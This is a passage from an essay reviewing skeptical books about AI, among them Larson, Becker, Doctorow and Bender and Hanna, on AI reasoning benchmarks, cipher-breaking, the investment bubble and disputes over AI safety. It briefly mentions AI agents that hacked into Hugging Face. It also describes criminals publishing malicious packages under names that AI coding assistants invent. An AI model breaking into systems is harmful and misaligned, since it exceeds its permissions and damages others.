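This is weak evidence, because the story resembles a well-known riddle about a barman and a gun, and ChatGPT didn't think of hiccups by itself. But it narrowed a huge range of possibilities to roughly the right one, something Dembski had thought "forever beyond the reach" of AI. A colleague of his suggested that ChatGPT might simply have far more hypotheses available than any person, much as a chess computer examines far more moves.

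### The Winograd schemas

Larson's book relies on a test of common sense called the Winograd schemas. Bender's sentence about the police and the protestors is an example, because changing one word changes whom "they" refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011, and Marcus's co-author Davis helped to develop it. They expected a program to need knowledge of the world to pass, since changing the word reverses the answer but hardly alters the statistics of the sentence.

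At a public contest in 2016, the best program got 58 percent right, while guessing would have gotten nearly half. In 2019, researchers took a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on about 44,000 similar puzzles. It then solved about 90 percent of the standard set. A year later, GPT-3 scored 88 percent without that extra training, though some of the test sentences had appeared in its training data.

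Programs had therefore largely beaten the test before Larson's book came out in 2021. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of the test by Davis, Marcus and three colleagues, concludes that the programs passed without acquiring common sense in general. That is fair, since a model can do well on short sentences and badly on longer problems. But it also means that the schemas were never good evidence for a barrier, because a system could pass them without the ability that computers supposedly lack.

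In his 2026 essay *After AI*, Larson admits that Anthropic's models "impressively" answered the hard language questions from his book. He adds that the company had used the book as training data, and he has joined a lawsuit about it. Copying may explain some of the answers, but it does not explain why current models also succeed on new sentences of the same type.

### Tests of abduction

Researchers have also tested abduction directly. In a test called ART, people or models read the beginning and end of a short story, then choose which of two possible events in between best explains the ending. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports early results in which a language model chose correctly 68.9 percent of the time and people 91.4 percent. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 87.2 percent. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November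 2026) reports 94 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a sample of 50 stories.

Longer mysteries, such as the detective puzzles in True Detective, are harder. People solve 47 percent of these puzzles on average, though the best solvers exceed 80 percent. GPT-5.4 solved 42.9 percent in the survey, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 73.3 percent of the AbductionBench sample. The samples and instructions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but models no longer seem worse than the average person at these puzzles.

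Choosing an explanation from a list is the easier part of abduction. On the ART stories in AbductionBench, models averaged 84.5 percent when choosing explanations and 38.2 percent when writing their own. The drop seems to fit Larson's argument, but an AI judge compared each written explanation with a single reference answer, so a model that suggested a film crew when the reference answer was a water truck could lose the point. The earlier survey instead compared explanations in pairs, and GPT-5.4's beat the human-written ones 71 percent of the time, although the survey used AI judges for several of its measures. Models can clearly produce plausible hypotheses, but it is less certain how often they produce the correct one.

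The models' most serious weakness is in revising a conclusion when they get new evidence. AbductionBench gave models evidence about a cyberattack a few items at a time and asked after each batch which group was responsible. In 78.5 percent of 400 trials, the model named the same group every time. Only 7 trials went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) reports another weakness. The researchers secretly changed the rules of a formal system, such as a simple mathematical language for describing computation, and let models compare its behaviour with the original. Models often noticed that something had changed but struggled to identify which rule. When several changes interacted, models frequently found only some of them.

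AbductionBench probably understates what AI can do. It left out the strongest models, and in the cyberattack test it turned off or minimized the extended reasoning that models normally do before answering, and ran each trial only once. The results show that abduction is uneven and often poor in ordinary models, but not that machine learning can't produce it.

The survey includes a comparison that fits poorly with Larson's argument. In three earlier studies, models had a median accuracy of 80 percent on tests of deduction, 42.5 percent on abduction and 29 percent on induction. The tests differed in difficulty, so the ranking may not mean much. Still, if systems trained by induction could do only induction, we would not expect them to score lowest on it.

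### Breaking old ciphers

Codebreaking requires repeated abduction. A codebreaker may see that one number is very common in a message and guess that it stands for the letter *e*. If the guess is right, other parts of the message should begin to look like words, which suggests further guesses. If they look like nonsense, the codebreaker tries something else.

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers this way. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, worked on an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals that described the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that he gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs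 normally done by different specialists.

Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution for him. Tomokiyo says AI has cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

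These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only repeat what its data contains, because nobody had published a full reading of the letter. Larson could answer that this was search, which he told TechTalks would not lead to abduction "without a revolution in thinking about inference". Church says that AI mostly brings "persistence", and many historians had been too busy to work on such letters. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, similarly credits AI's skill at "lots of searching and testing". A reader of his blog linked to a refutation of that solution, so it is a less secure example than Church's letter.

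Search is probably a large part of the explanation. But a program that tried keys at random would get nowhere with most of these ciphers, so the models must also have been good at choosing which guesses to test. Ciphers are unusual in that a correct guess soon produces readable text, which confirms it. AI's recent mathematical discoveries share this advantage, because a proof can be checked. Copernicus had to wait for others to confirm his idea, and success with ciphers is weak evidence of ability on problems whose answers take decades to test. Tomokiyo also expects some ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data, which fits Larson's view that machine learning depends on data. Human codebreakers have the same trouble with short or isolated texts.

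### The claim that AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Larson in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, which constantly changes and interacts with its surroundings, and that no mathematics can model such a system accurately enough to predict its behaviour. Since a computer can run only what mathematics can model, they conclude that AGI is impossible. They also conclude that machines will not master human conversation, a prediction published a few months before ChatGPT came out. They may well be right that nobody can simulate a whole brain, but an LLM does not simulate one, just as an aeroplane doesn't simulate a bird. To prove AGI impossible, they would have to show that only something that works like a brain can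 do what a brain does. Larson's more modest claim doesn't require this, and a single breakthrough would not refute it.

### What Larson thinks now

In 2023 Larson was still confident that LLMs were a limited technology. In a newsletter passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Mythic AI is Dangerous* (2023), he called them "certainly impressive" but said they could not drive a car or operate in the natural world. He considered it an "open question" whether AI could ever reach human-level intelligence.

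*After AI* concedes more. Larson writes that AI has made a "quantum jump" in his own field, language processing. The advance disappoints him because it came from removing a constraint on how models process sentences and then adding enormous amounts of text and computing power. "We didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves," he says, and he still thinks human intelligence works differently. He now worries more about people losing skills and technology companies gaining power. His next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the investor Chee-We Ng, argues for AI that supports human judgement, according to Massive Bookshop's description. Larson expects it in January, but the shop lists it for May 2027.

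His disappointment is reasonable for a scientist who wanted to understand the mind. But his first book said that the field needed "a fundamental theory of abduction" and was stuck in traps without one. Language processing then made its largest advance without such a theory, which weakens the book's forecast. If AI can keep improving this way, the absence of a theory is little reassurance that AGI is far off, and researchers may build the next large advance before they understand it.

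## What do Adam Becker and Cory Doctorow add?

Larson asks what computers can do. Adam Becker and Cory Doctorow also doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, but they are more interested in why people have put so much faith and money into AI. Becker blames an ideology, and Doctorow blames the way investors value shares.

### Becker on technological salvation

In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) writes that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Sam Altman and others believe the only good future has trillions of people living in space, practically immortal and served by superintelligent machines. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) describes where Becker thinks this vision came from. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined machines that could make themselves ever smarter and so bring about the Singularity.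 Members of an online movement called rationalism worried that such machines might not share human interests. Longtermists, who give future people as much weight as living ones, added that humanity might have quadrillions of descendants among the stars.

Becker calls the result the "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that people need only "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". Its parts support one another. Endless growth would need more energy than the Earth can supply, so people would have to go into space, and believers expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacles. As Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, the ideology also leads billionaires to believe that what is good for them is good for humanity.

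### Does growth have to stop in time?

Becker objects to endless growth on physical grounds. Energy use has risen by roughly 3 percent a year for a few centuries, doubling about every 23 years. If that continued, he says, people would use all the energy on Earth within a couple of hundred years, the Sun's entire output a thousand years later, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years after that.

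At 3 percent a year, energy use grows by a factor *F* in ln(*F*) / ln(1.03) years. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Energy use would grow by that factor in about 730 years, so Becker's thousand years is, if anything, too long.

Growth can't last forever, but an intelligence explosion wouldn't have to last forever to be dangerous. Self-improving AI would also run into limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity, but the risk argument depends on whether it would far surpass people first. The chain reaction in an atomic bomb ends in about a millionth of a second, which is long enough to destroy a city. To answer the risk argument, Becker would need to find a limit that takes effect near the human level, and the limit set by the Sun's output is far above that.

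### Is intelligence a quantity?

Becker also objects to treating intelligence as something engineers can make more of. He calls AGI and superintelligence "extraordinarily ill-defined". In a passage that Hendrix quotes, he doubts that increasing "the amount of intelligence" ("whatever that might mean") applied to global warming, inequality or the threat of nuclear war would solve them.

This is a better objection to an intelligence explosion. A machine that gained some intelligence could use it to gain more if intelligence were a single quantity. But if it is a collection of skills, a machine might become much better at writing code without becoming better at deciding which experiments to run, and people would still limit the speed of research, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Still, skill at hacking was enough for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, however intelligence is defined.

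Altman has suggested dealing with climate change by building a superintelligence and asking it for help. Becker replies that people already have most of the technology they need and that the real problem is political persuasion, so a superintelligence could solve it only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that". This is a good argument against Altman's proposal, but it doesn't reassure people who fear a takeover, because Becker gives no reason why a superintelligence couldn't take over. He supposes that such a machine might exist only for the sake of argument, and his dismissal of the danger depends on his confidence that it won't.

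### A book about an idea

Farrell admires Becker's book but says it is "not about AI as a working technology". That omission is the book's main weakness as an answer to the risk argument. Like Bender and Hanna, Becker can trace the idea of superintelligence to fiction and explain its appeal, but this doesn't show that the idea is false.

Farrell also suggests that dreams of eternal life may have inspired people to build AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive. He compares this to the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work hard and save, which helped create the capital that the modern economy needed. If Farrell is right, an unscientific ideology could still produce a powerful machine, which should worry Becker.

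Becker could reply that he set out to explain power, because those who set the terms of debate about the future gain power now. For example, Farrell says, based partly on private conversations, that prominent Biden administration officials expected something like the Singularity soon, and that this was their main reason for denying China the most advanced chips. Yet most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that current methods would soon lead to self-improving AGI. An idea with that much influence deserves scrutiny even if the technology behind it works.

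Ideology explains the investment less convincingly. A reviewer of *More Everything Forever*, quoted by Book Marks, doubts that most technologists are as "blithe or blinkered" as Becker sometimes suggests. Pension fund managers can also buy technology shares without wanting to colonise space. Doctorow told Salon (2026) that too many people regard bubbles as "an ideological thing, instead of a material thing". He thinks investors and executives have rational motives for inflating them.

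### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Those motives affect people at work. In the study of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, such as someone riding a bicycle or wearing a hearing aid, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine. Amazon's delivery drivers, for example, work while cameras monitor their eyes and mouths, and they are in the van only because it can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. Doctorow says the difference is whether workers can choose when and how to use the technology. He thinks this explains why some people swear that AI has improved their work while others find the same tools worse than useless.

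In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture based on the book, Doctorow uses radiologists as an example. Suppose a hospital has ten who each read 100 X-rays a day. The hospital could buy an AI system that gives a second opinion, and ask the radiologists to look again whenever it flags a possible tumour that they missed. These radiologists, who are centaurs, might then each read only 98 X-rays a day, so the work would cost more, but they would find more cancers.

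Doctorow says nobody is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology more expensive. He imagines a salesman advising a hospital to fire nine of its ten radiologists and split the savings with the AI company. The AI would read all 1,000 of the day's X-rays, and the remaining radiologist would approve its reports. In an eight-hour day, the radiologist would have less than half a minute for each X-ray, down from almost five minutes, and would take the blame if the AI missed a tumour. Doctorow calls this person an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

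More time would not fully solve the problem, because people find it hard to stay alert for things that rarely happen. Airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but miss guns and bombs that government testers smuggle past them. The more reliable the AI is, the less practice the radiologist gets at catching its mistakes. The radiologist example is hypothetical, and Doctorow told Democracy Now! that he wasn't predicting this outcome, since radiologists are in short supply and have bargaining power.

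Programmers face a similar problem. Suppose the standard component for reading web pages is called lib.html.text.parsing and the one for Word files is lib.docx.text.parsing, but the one for PDFs is lib.text.pdf.parsing. An AI that follows the pattern may write code that uses lib.pdf.text.parsing, which doesn't exist. Criminals who foresee this mistake can publish a malicious component under that name. A test run may not reveal the problem, because the component can do its job while also stealing data. An experienced programmer might notice the wrong name, but employers most want to save money on experienced programmers, because their salaries are high.

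In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler suggests that reverse centaurs may exist only until automation is complete. The driver would help an automated van only until a robot could deliver the parcel. Doctorow accepts that society would still have to look after the people AI replaced. But he also wants workers to win over the public by warning that AI will give them worse products, and that warning would fail if the products were good.

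### The story behind the share price

Doctorow's explanation of the bubble starts with how investors price a company. A share is a claim on future profits, so investors pay more if they expect profits to grow. By his figures, they value Amazon at 36 times its yearly earnings and Target, a retailer they consider mature, at 10 times. At those multiples, a growing company that earns $10 billion a year is worth $360 billion. If investors decide that it has stopped growing and start to value it like Target, its value falls 72 percent, to $100 billion, even though its profits are the same.

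The company also loses a cheap way to pay for things, since it can use new shares to hire people or buy competitors only while people want those shares. Executives have reason to fear slower growth. When Facebook reported slightly slower American growth than expected in early 2022, investors cut its value by $240 billion in a day.

A company that dominates its market has little room to grow there, so its executives need a story about growing somewhere else. Doctorow says they have told such stories about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and now tell one about AI. In this story, an employer replaces a worker with AI, keeps half the worker's wages and gives the other half to the AI company. Across the economy, that would be worth trillions of dollars. He thinks technology companies fire their own programmers partly as an advertisement, since customers will believe that AI can replace anyone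 if it can replace people who are so well paid. Replacing illustrators matters much less financially, because their combined wages are tiny compared with the cost of running AI.

Doctorow says AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss that it can. In *The AI that we'll have after AI*, Doctorow (2025) compared the industry's revenue of $45 billion a year with the $2 trillion he said it would need to recover its existing and announced investments. By June 2026 he estimated the bubble at $1.4 trillion, double its size when he wrote the book, though revenue had also grown.

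Doctorow explains well why executives would exaggerate, but they would have the same motive to promote AI if it really could replace workers. To show that AI is a bubble, he also needs to show that it can't do the work, or can't do it at a profit. His financial argument therefore depends on the technical question he treats as less important.

*The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow*, a critique on the website Neon Vagabond, objects that Doctorow uses the finances of the companies now selling the technology to judge what it can earn. A company can lose money on a useful product because it charges too little or spends too much on the next version. Doctorow expects the technology to outlive many of these companies, which partly answers the objection.

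### What a crash would leave behind

Doctorow compares AI with earlier frauds and bubbles. Enron left almost nothing useful, but WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose chief executive went to prison for fraud, left fibre-optic cable in the ground that Doctorow's own internet connection now uses. He expects AI to leave skilled programmers looking for work, cheap graphics chips, and open-source models that run on ordinary computers. These models can already transcribe speech, summarise documents and remove the background from a photograph. Without the bubble, he says, people would call these tools "plugins" and be pleasantly surprised.

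He also thinks programmers could make the models far more efficient, because American companies, whose big spending impresses investors, have had little reason to try. Chinese developers can't buy the best chips and have had to manage with less. He describes a demonstration in which a voice assistant that answers questions about a dishwasher runs on a chip costing a few dollars.

The comparison with fibre is weakest for the chips. Cable lasts for decades, but Doctorow himself says that AI companies' chips wear out in two or three years. They might last longer with lighter use, but the models and skills left behind are more durable. The models also complicate his warning that chatbots will vanish after a crash and leave nobody to do the jobs they took, because employers could switch to cheap open-source models and keep their reverse centaurs.

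### Doctorow on existential risk

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow calls worry about intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He compares adding data and chips to a language model with breeding faster horses in the hope that one will give birth to a locomotive. He does recognise a danger from weapons, telling Salon that many people could die if an error-prone system chose targets too quickly for anyone to check, but he sees no need for a moratorium on AI. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, Doctorow (2026) says the "real existential AI threat" is that governments will respond to a crash with austerity, and that hardship will drive people towards fascism.

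He also argues that campaigns against extinction cost AI companies nothing, because no company plans to earn money by turning people into paperclips. That is true of a law against extinction itself, but many safety advocates want a limit on training powerful models, which would cost the companies a great deal.

The title of Doctorow's essay refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He asks how much money people must spend looking for superintelligence before they admit that it isn't there. Investors should answer that question, but it doesn't apply to people who want to stop the search, because they aren't asking for the money. The comparison with Pascal also fails if the risk isn't tiny. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the blogger Ozy Brennan's point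 that governments routinely take risks of 1 percent into account.

The reviewer's best objection, which also applies to Bender and Hanna, is that an AI wouldn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. Doctorow says that more computing power won't make a language model conscious. Yet in his own essay he describes corporations as "artificial lifeforms" that people created, lost control of and now have reason to fear, without claiming that they are conscious.

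Doctorow could reply that corporations have lawyers, money and political influence, which a chatbot lacks. He proposes that safety advocates first help him defeat corporate power by building public alternatives to American technology, and promises to help them fight the "evil god" afterwards if it is still a threat. The alliance makes sense if there is time to do both.

### Garrison Lovely's Obsolete

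The journalist Garrison Lovely criticizes the AI industry and also takes extinction seriously. In his book *Obsolete* (2026), he rejects the choice between seeing AI as an existing harm and as an existential threat. Like Doctorow, he thinks the companies want to replace workers. But his May 2026 appearance on Novara Media was titled "AI Is Not a Bubble. The Reality Is Far Worse", and in September he called in *The Guardian* for people to shut AI down.

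The two concerns can also strengthen each other. The Effective Altruism Forum's reviewer argues that reverse centaurs may be an early stage of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control because institutions keep handing decisions to machines for convenience. A hospital that has fired nine of its ten radiologists can't easily go back to human diagnosis, even if it finds good reason to distrust the AI.

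## How do the books portray people who work on AI safety?

Doctorow proposes an alliance with safety advocates, the people who work on or campaign about severe risks from advanced AI, but he treats their warnings as advertising for the companies that he and they both distrust. Some of the other authors are harsher, and some are much kinder. They disagree mainly about whether safety advocates are dishonest, sincere but deluded, or simply wrong.

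### Bender and Hanna on doomers

Bender and Hanna are the harshest. According to *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”*, the technology journalist Wink's reading notes on their book, they call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" and write that "AI doomerism isn't worth taking seriously".

Bender and Hanna trace AI safety to fantasies about alignment rather than to systems safety engineering, the discipline that studies how accidents happen in complex systems such as aircraft. Their history is roughly fair, since many of the early writers were philosophers and futurists. But a field can adopt better methods later, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies a standard method from systems safety to advanced AI.

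Bender and Hanna don't want safety advocates as allies. Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, linked fears of catastrophe to the present harms that Bender and Hanna study. They reject the link because "the two fields start from different premises". Their own work starts from civil rights and from racial and economic equality. They also object to the investor Marc Andreessen's attack on AI safety, his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", partly because it makes safety advocates look like his only opponents.

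The comparison with a coin hides a difference that matters to lawmakers. Andreessen wants companies to build AI as fast as possible, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to found the field of AI safety, wants governments to stop them. The skeptics disagree about this among themselves. Marcus signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and criticised Bender and Hanna for attacking it.

Bender and Hanna also question safety advocates' sincerity. In the passage on climate change that Walters quotes, they describe the advocates as "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity". The November 2026 notes to *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* go further with the word "grifters", which implies that the advocates deceive people for gain. Deception is much harder to show than error, and an argument against the advocates' predictions doesn't show that they are deceiving anyone.

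### Authors who blame the companies

Marcus directs his anger at executives. In the chapter that Fortune printed, he complains that dozens of technology leaders signed a warning about extinction in May 2023 but none of them "appears to have slowed down one bit". He treats independent scientists differently. When Yann LeCun plays down the danger of open-source AI, Marcus notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, disagree. He saves some of his worst insults for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and calls their movement "an intellectual failure".

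Narayanan and Kapoor mostly don't question the motives of people who work on AI safety. They doubt the value of research on aligning a future superintelligence, but they don't call the researchers frauds, and they gave safety advocates some credit after the Hugging Face break-in. This makes their criticism more useful to the people they criticise, who can respond with evidence about AI instead of defending their honesty.

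Doctorow focuses less on individual researchers than on how their warnings affect investors. According to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, a review of his book, he thinks hype and doom are parts of the same sales pitch, because warning that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. The review gives *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a prime example. Their book may make the technology look impressive, but a company that followed their advice would have to abandon its most ambitious product.

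### Becker's true believers

Becker thinks the people he writes about are sincere. He opens *More Everything Forever* with Yudkowsky, who has promised "mansions with robotic servants for everyone" if AI goes well and predicted extinction if it doesn't. For his chapter on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, Becker visited Trajan House in Oxford, where several of the movement's organisations had offices.

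In his interview with Hendrix, Becker called technology billionaires "true believers". He said their ideas give them "moral absolution" and a promise that they can escape every limit, including death. He traced those ideas to eugenics and to Christian prophecies about the end of the world, both "filtered through bad readings of science fiction".

This describes Elon Musk better than it describes a researcher who tests whether models deceive their users. Farrell, who admires the book, makes a similar distinction. He thinks founders have trouble understanding criticism when their next round of funding depends on not understanding it, but ordinary engineers and writers face fewer such temptations. He adds that the great majority of people in this community are probably "not unusually hypocritical".

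Becker later reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Atlantic* under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", as Karpf mentions in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. A useful idiot sincerely serves a cause without understanding whose cause it is, so the headline implies that safety advocates help the companies by accident. The term is an insult but not an accusation of lying, whereas Doctorow's publisher makes the stronger claim that such warnings are calculated.

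### What TESCREAL means

Some of these criticisms draw on the acronym TESCREAL, which Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres invented. Gebru was one of Bender's co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute, DAIR. *The AI Con* uses the term, which stands for seven movements or beliefs. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines them roughly as follows.

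- **Transhumanism**: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- **Extropianism**: people should settle space and create minds very different from their own.
- **Singularitarianism**: people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism**: nearly the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism**: Yudkowsky's community, which tries to improve people's reasoning and decisions.
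- **Effective altruism**: the movement whose offices Becker visited in Oxford.
- **Longtermism**: the distant future matters greatly in ethics.

In the 2024 DAIR paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build it. They write that people in the movement use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

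The paper also argues that engineers can test a system with a definite purpose but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it should do. This technical argument, which appears in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry or prejudices. Many safety advocates could accept it, since they too believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

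Brennan, whose essay appeared in a magazine close to effective altruism, agrees that the label has a use. To understand arguments in Silicon Valley, outsiders need to know what people there take for granted. Yudkowsky and Andreessen reach opposite conclusions about AI, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

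Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become a new kind of being. Safety advocates also disagree with one another. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky's book, his institute regards the rest of the field as delusional for not admitting that humanity is doomed.

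In *Against TESCREALISM*, Bentham's Bulldog calls this way of arguing one of the worst there is, because a critic can always invent a set that contains the target and several bad things, then blame the target for the rest of the set. The objection is a little too strong here, because the set isn't arbitrary. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both call themselves transhumanists, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. Historians can legitimately study those links, which may explain some people's blind spots, but the links have no bearing on whether a capable machine would resist being switched off.

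Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years, not on what they think about distant generations.

### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

The belief that extinction talk is marketing combines three claims:

1. AI companies benefit from seeming powerful.
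2. They spread warnings of extinction for that reason.
3. The warnings are therefore false.

There is good evidence that companies benefit from seeming powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI and made it "central to their marketing efforts". It is less clear that they benefit from seeming deadly. The rise in share price that Marcus documents followed Google's misleading Gemini video, which had nothing to do with danger. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* draws a more specific mechanism from Doctorow's book. An employer who believes AI is becoming dangerously powerful may see its progress as inevitable and spend money on it now instead of on staff. That is plausible, but frightening people can also bring regulation and drive customers away.

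The evidence about motives is mixed. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with him, as Samrat X and Sharma (2026) recount in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later. Gebru told Duran (2026) in *The REAL danger of AI* that the companies had stepped up such talk because they had share offerings coming and wanted defence contracts. She hears in it a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

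This reading explains why someone would warn about a technology while raising money to build it, but it can be hard to disprove. Gebru added that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to offer shares. If a warning is self-serving whether or not a company sells shares, no decision about selling them could count against this reading.

Critics also suspect that large companies ask for regulation because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Altman did back a new agency in 2023, and a licence that takes a large legal department to obtain would help OpenAI. But whether a rule favours large companies depends on what it requires. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the idea that only trillion-dollar companies can comply with regulations "sheer drivel", since sandwich shops face far more regulation than AI companies do.

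The companies didn't invent the fear, since Bostrom's paperclip example is older than OpenAI. Gebru herself remembers asking Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than climate change. He answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human but AI could.

Safety advocates have also attacked the companies that supposedly profit from their message. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The center had drafted the 2023 extinction warning that the executives signed. Its new statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to its newsletter. Such criticism would be unlikely to help sell shares, so it is strong evidence that many advocates aren't working for the companies, though it shows little about what Amodei believes.

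The views of employees are more useful here. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. The report isn't decisive, because a rumour about a model too powerful to sell may impress investors. But a company can't earn money from customers with a model it never releases, and employees who own shares would lose money if training stopped.

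A lawsuit filed in September 2026 fits either view. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. If warnings lead to lawsuits, they are an expensive kind of advertising, but competitors who all slow down can save a lot of money, which would be a selfish reason to agree. The lawsuit's claims are only allegations and don't establish anyone's motive.

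The evidence suggests that some executives both believe the warnings and find them useful. It gives little support to the charge that safety advocates in general are part of a sales campaign.

Even proof of a selfish motive would not make the warnings false. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as an executive says. Suppose too that he is so eager to impress investors that he would issue the warning with 90 percent probability whether or not the danger was real. By Bayes' rule, your estimate after hearing him should be

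(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.05

The warning isn't evidence either way, so your estimate stays at 5 percent. To lower it, a critic would have to show that executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger, or find evidence about the technology itself. Samrat X and Sharma write that AI bosses may be trying to fool people, that AI may also kill people, and that the two possibilities are "not mutually exclusive".

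### Caricatures of the skeptics

People who defend AI or AI safety sometimes treat the skeptics no better. *"The AI Con" Con* accuses Bender and Hanna of treating ChatGPT's word prediction as proof that AI is neither useful nor conscious. But they also base their case against its usefulness on what happened when people relied on it, as with the eating disorder chatbot, and they approve of some narrower tools. Other defenders dismiss the term TESCREAL as a conspiracy theory, although Gebru and Torres can point to real overlaps among the people it covers.

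Brennan quotes Torres's calls to halt technological innovation and end economic growth, and asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. The question is fair if Torres means the words literally. Brennan admits that Torres may mean only that people should avoid unusually dangerous technologies, but then spends several paragraphs refuting the literal version.

The Effective Altruism Forum's reviewer calls Doctorow's account of present-day AI "extremely clear and accurate". He asks other safety advocates not to gang up on Doctorow and hopes to recruit him as a messenger for their movement.

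## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Most of the skeptical books say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, which could do damage even if the warnings are sincere. Bender and Hanna write that p(doom) has become "a fixation of lawmakers, venture capitalists, and Silicon Valley's managerial class", and that it leaves people "too distracted to see the daily harms being done in its name". Marcus blames the companies. He says they got many governments to take stories of imminent doom seriously, which kept attention off misinformation, a problem the companies have no good solution for. Becker's complaint is broader. He thinks visions of the far future divert people from global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war, according to Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*.

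Talk of extinction could distract from present harms by making the public worry less about them, leading lawmakers to spend less time on them, or drawing money and researchers away from them. The evidence counts against the claim about the public and, at least in the United States, gives little support to the claim about lawmakers. There is too little evidence to settle the claim about money and researchers.

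### What the public worries about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

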